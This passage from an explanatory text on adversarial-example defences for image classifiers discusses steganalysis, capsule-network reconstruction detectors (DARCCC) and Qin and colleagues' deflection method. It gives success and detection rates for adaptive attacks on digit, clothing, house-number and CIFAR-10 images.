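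Their attacks were untargeted and so had no payload, but steganalysis should apply to all three kinds because it tests for disturbances in the pixels. The feature-matched images of Sabour and colleagues allowed changes of up to 10 levels, so they should be easier to detect unless the changes are specially hidden. A universal perturbation is also weaker because it repeats the same pattern in every image. A 5% false-alarm rate is a serious drawback in practice because it means rejecting one ordinary photograph in 20.

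### Redrawing the predicted class

If a classifier answers "dog", a defender can ask for a picture of the dog. *DARCCC* (2018) introduced this idea, class-conditional reconstruction, using a capsule network. Such a network produces a short list of numbers for each class, describing how an object of that class would look in the picture, for example its position and slant. A second network, trained to copy the input, redraws the picture from the predicted class's numbers alone. If $v$ is that list and $g$ the redrawing network, the detector rejects the picture when

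$$\|g(v) - x'\|_2 > \theta .$$

Qin and colleagues set the threshold $\theta$ so that the detector rejected 5% of ordinary pictures. If the network calls a perturbed 4 a 3, the redrawn digit should differ from the visible 4. This detector comes closest of all those here to testing for decoupling directly, because it compares the network's answer with what the picture shows.

Standard attacks on handwritten digits fooled the capsule network up to 99% of the time when aimed at a chosen digit, but at most 2% also escaped detection. The researchers then designed an attack that alternates between two steps, one raising the target's score and the other reducing the difference between the picture and its redrawn version. The table shows how often it fooled the classifier and how often it also went undetected:

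| Pictures | Capsule network: fooled | Undetected | Convolutional network: fooled | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 50.7% | 33.7% | 98.6% | 68.1% |
| Items of clothing | 53.7% | 29.8% | 89.8% | 84.4% |
| House numbers | 82.0% | 79.2% | 99.0% | 97.9% |

By this measure, the defence mostly failed on images of house numbers. But many of the undetected images made to attack the capsule network looked like the target digit, so a person might well have given the same answer as the network.

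Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, made this side effect the goal. They call an attack deflected if it can succeed only by making the picture resemble its target. They added two checks. The predicted class must give a redrawing closer to the input than any other class does, and the network must give the redrawn picture the same label as the input. On CIFAR-10, an attack adapted to the full defence fooled the classifier undetected 28.9% of the time, compared with about 98% for adapted attacks on two earlier detectors. Much of the improvement comes from the classifier itself, which the attack fooled only 46.8% of the time. More than half of the successful attacks still went undetected.

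They also had five people label each of a set of house-number images perturbed with a budget of 16/255. The attacks had been computed on a substitute network, and had fooled the defended network and escaped detection. Counting only unanimous answers, people gave the target's label to 69.7% of these images, compared with 14.3% for attacks on an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 25/255 made the images harder to identify, but even then they did not reliably look like the target.

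Redrawing should work especially well against feature-matched payloads. If the perturbed car produced exactly the same list of numbers as the photograph of Max, the second network would redraw Max, whatever the car looked like. The attacker would have to give up part of the match to make the redrawn picture look more like a car. A label-only or universal attack gives the attacker more freedom, because any list of numbers that gives the answer "dog" will do, including one that the second network would redraw as something close to the car. Qin and colleagues tested only attacks aimed at labels, so the advantage against feature matching is still a prediction.

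The method also depends on a network that can redraw photographs well. Qin and colleagues doubt that it would suit ImageNet, where two pictures of the same thing can differ greatly pixel by pixel. A description of a dog also includes little about the sofa behind it, so the redrawn picture could differ from the original even when nobody has tampered with the original.
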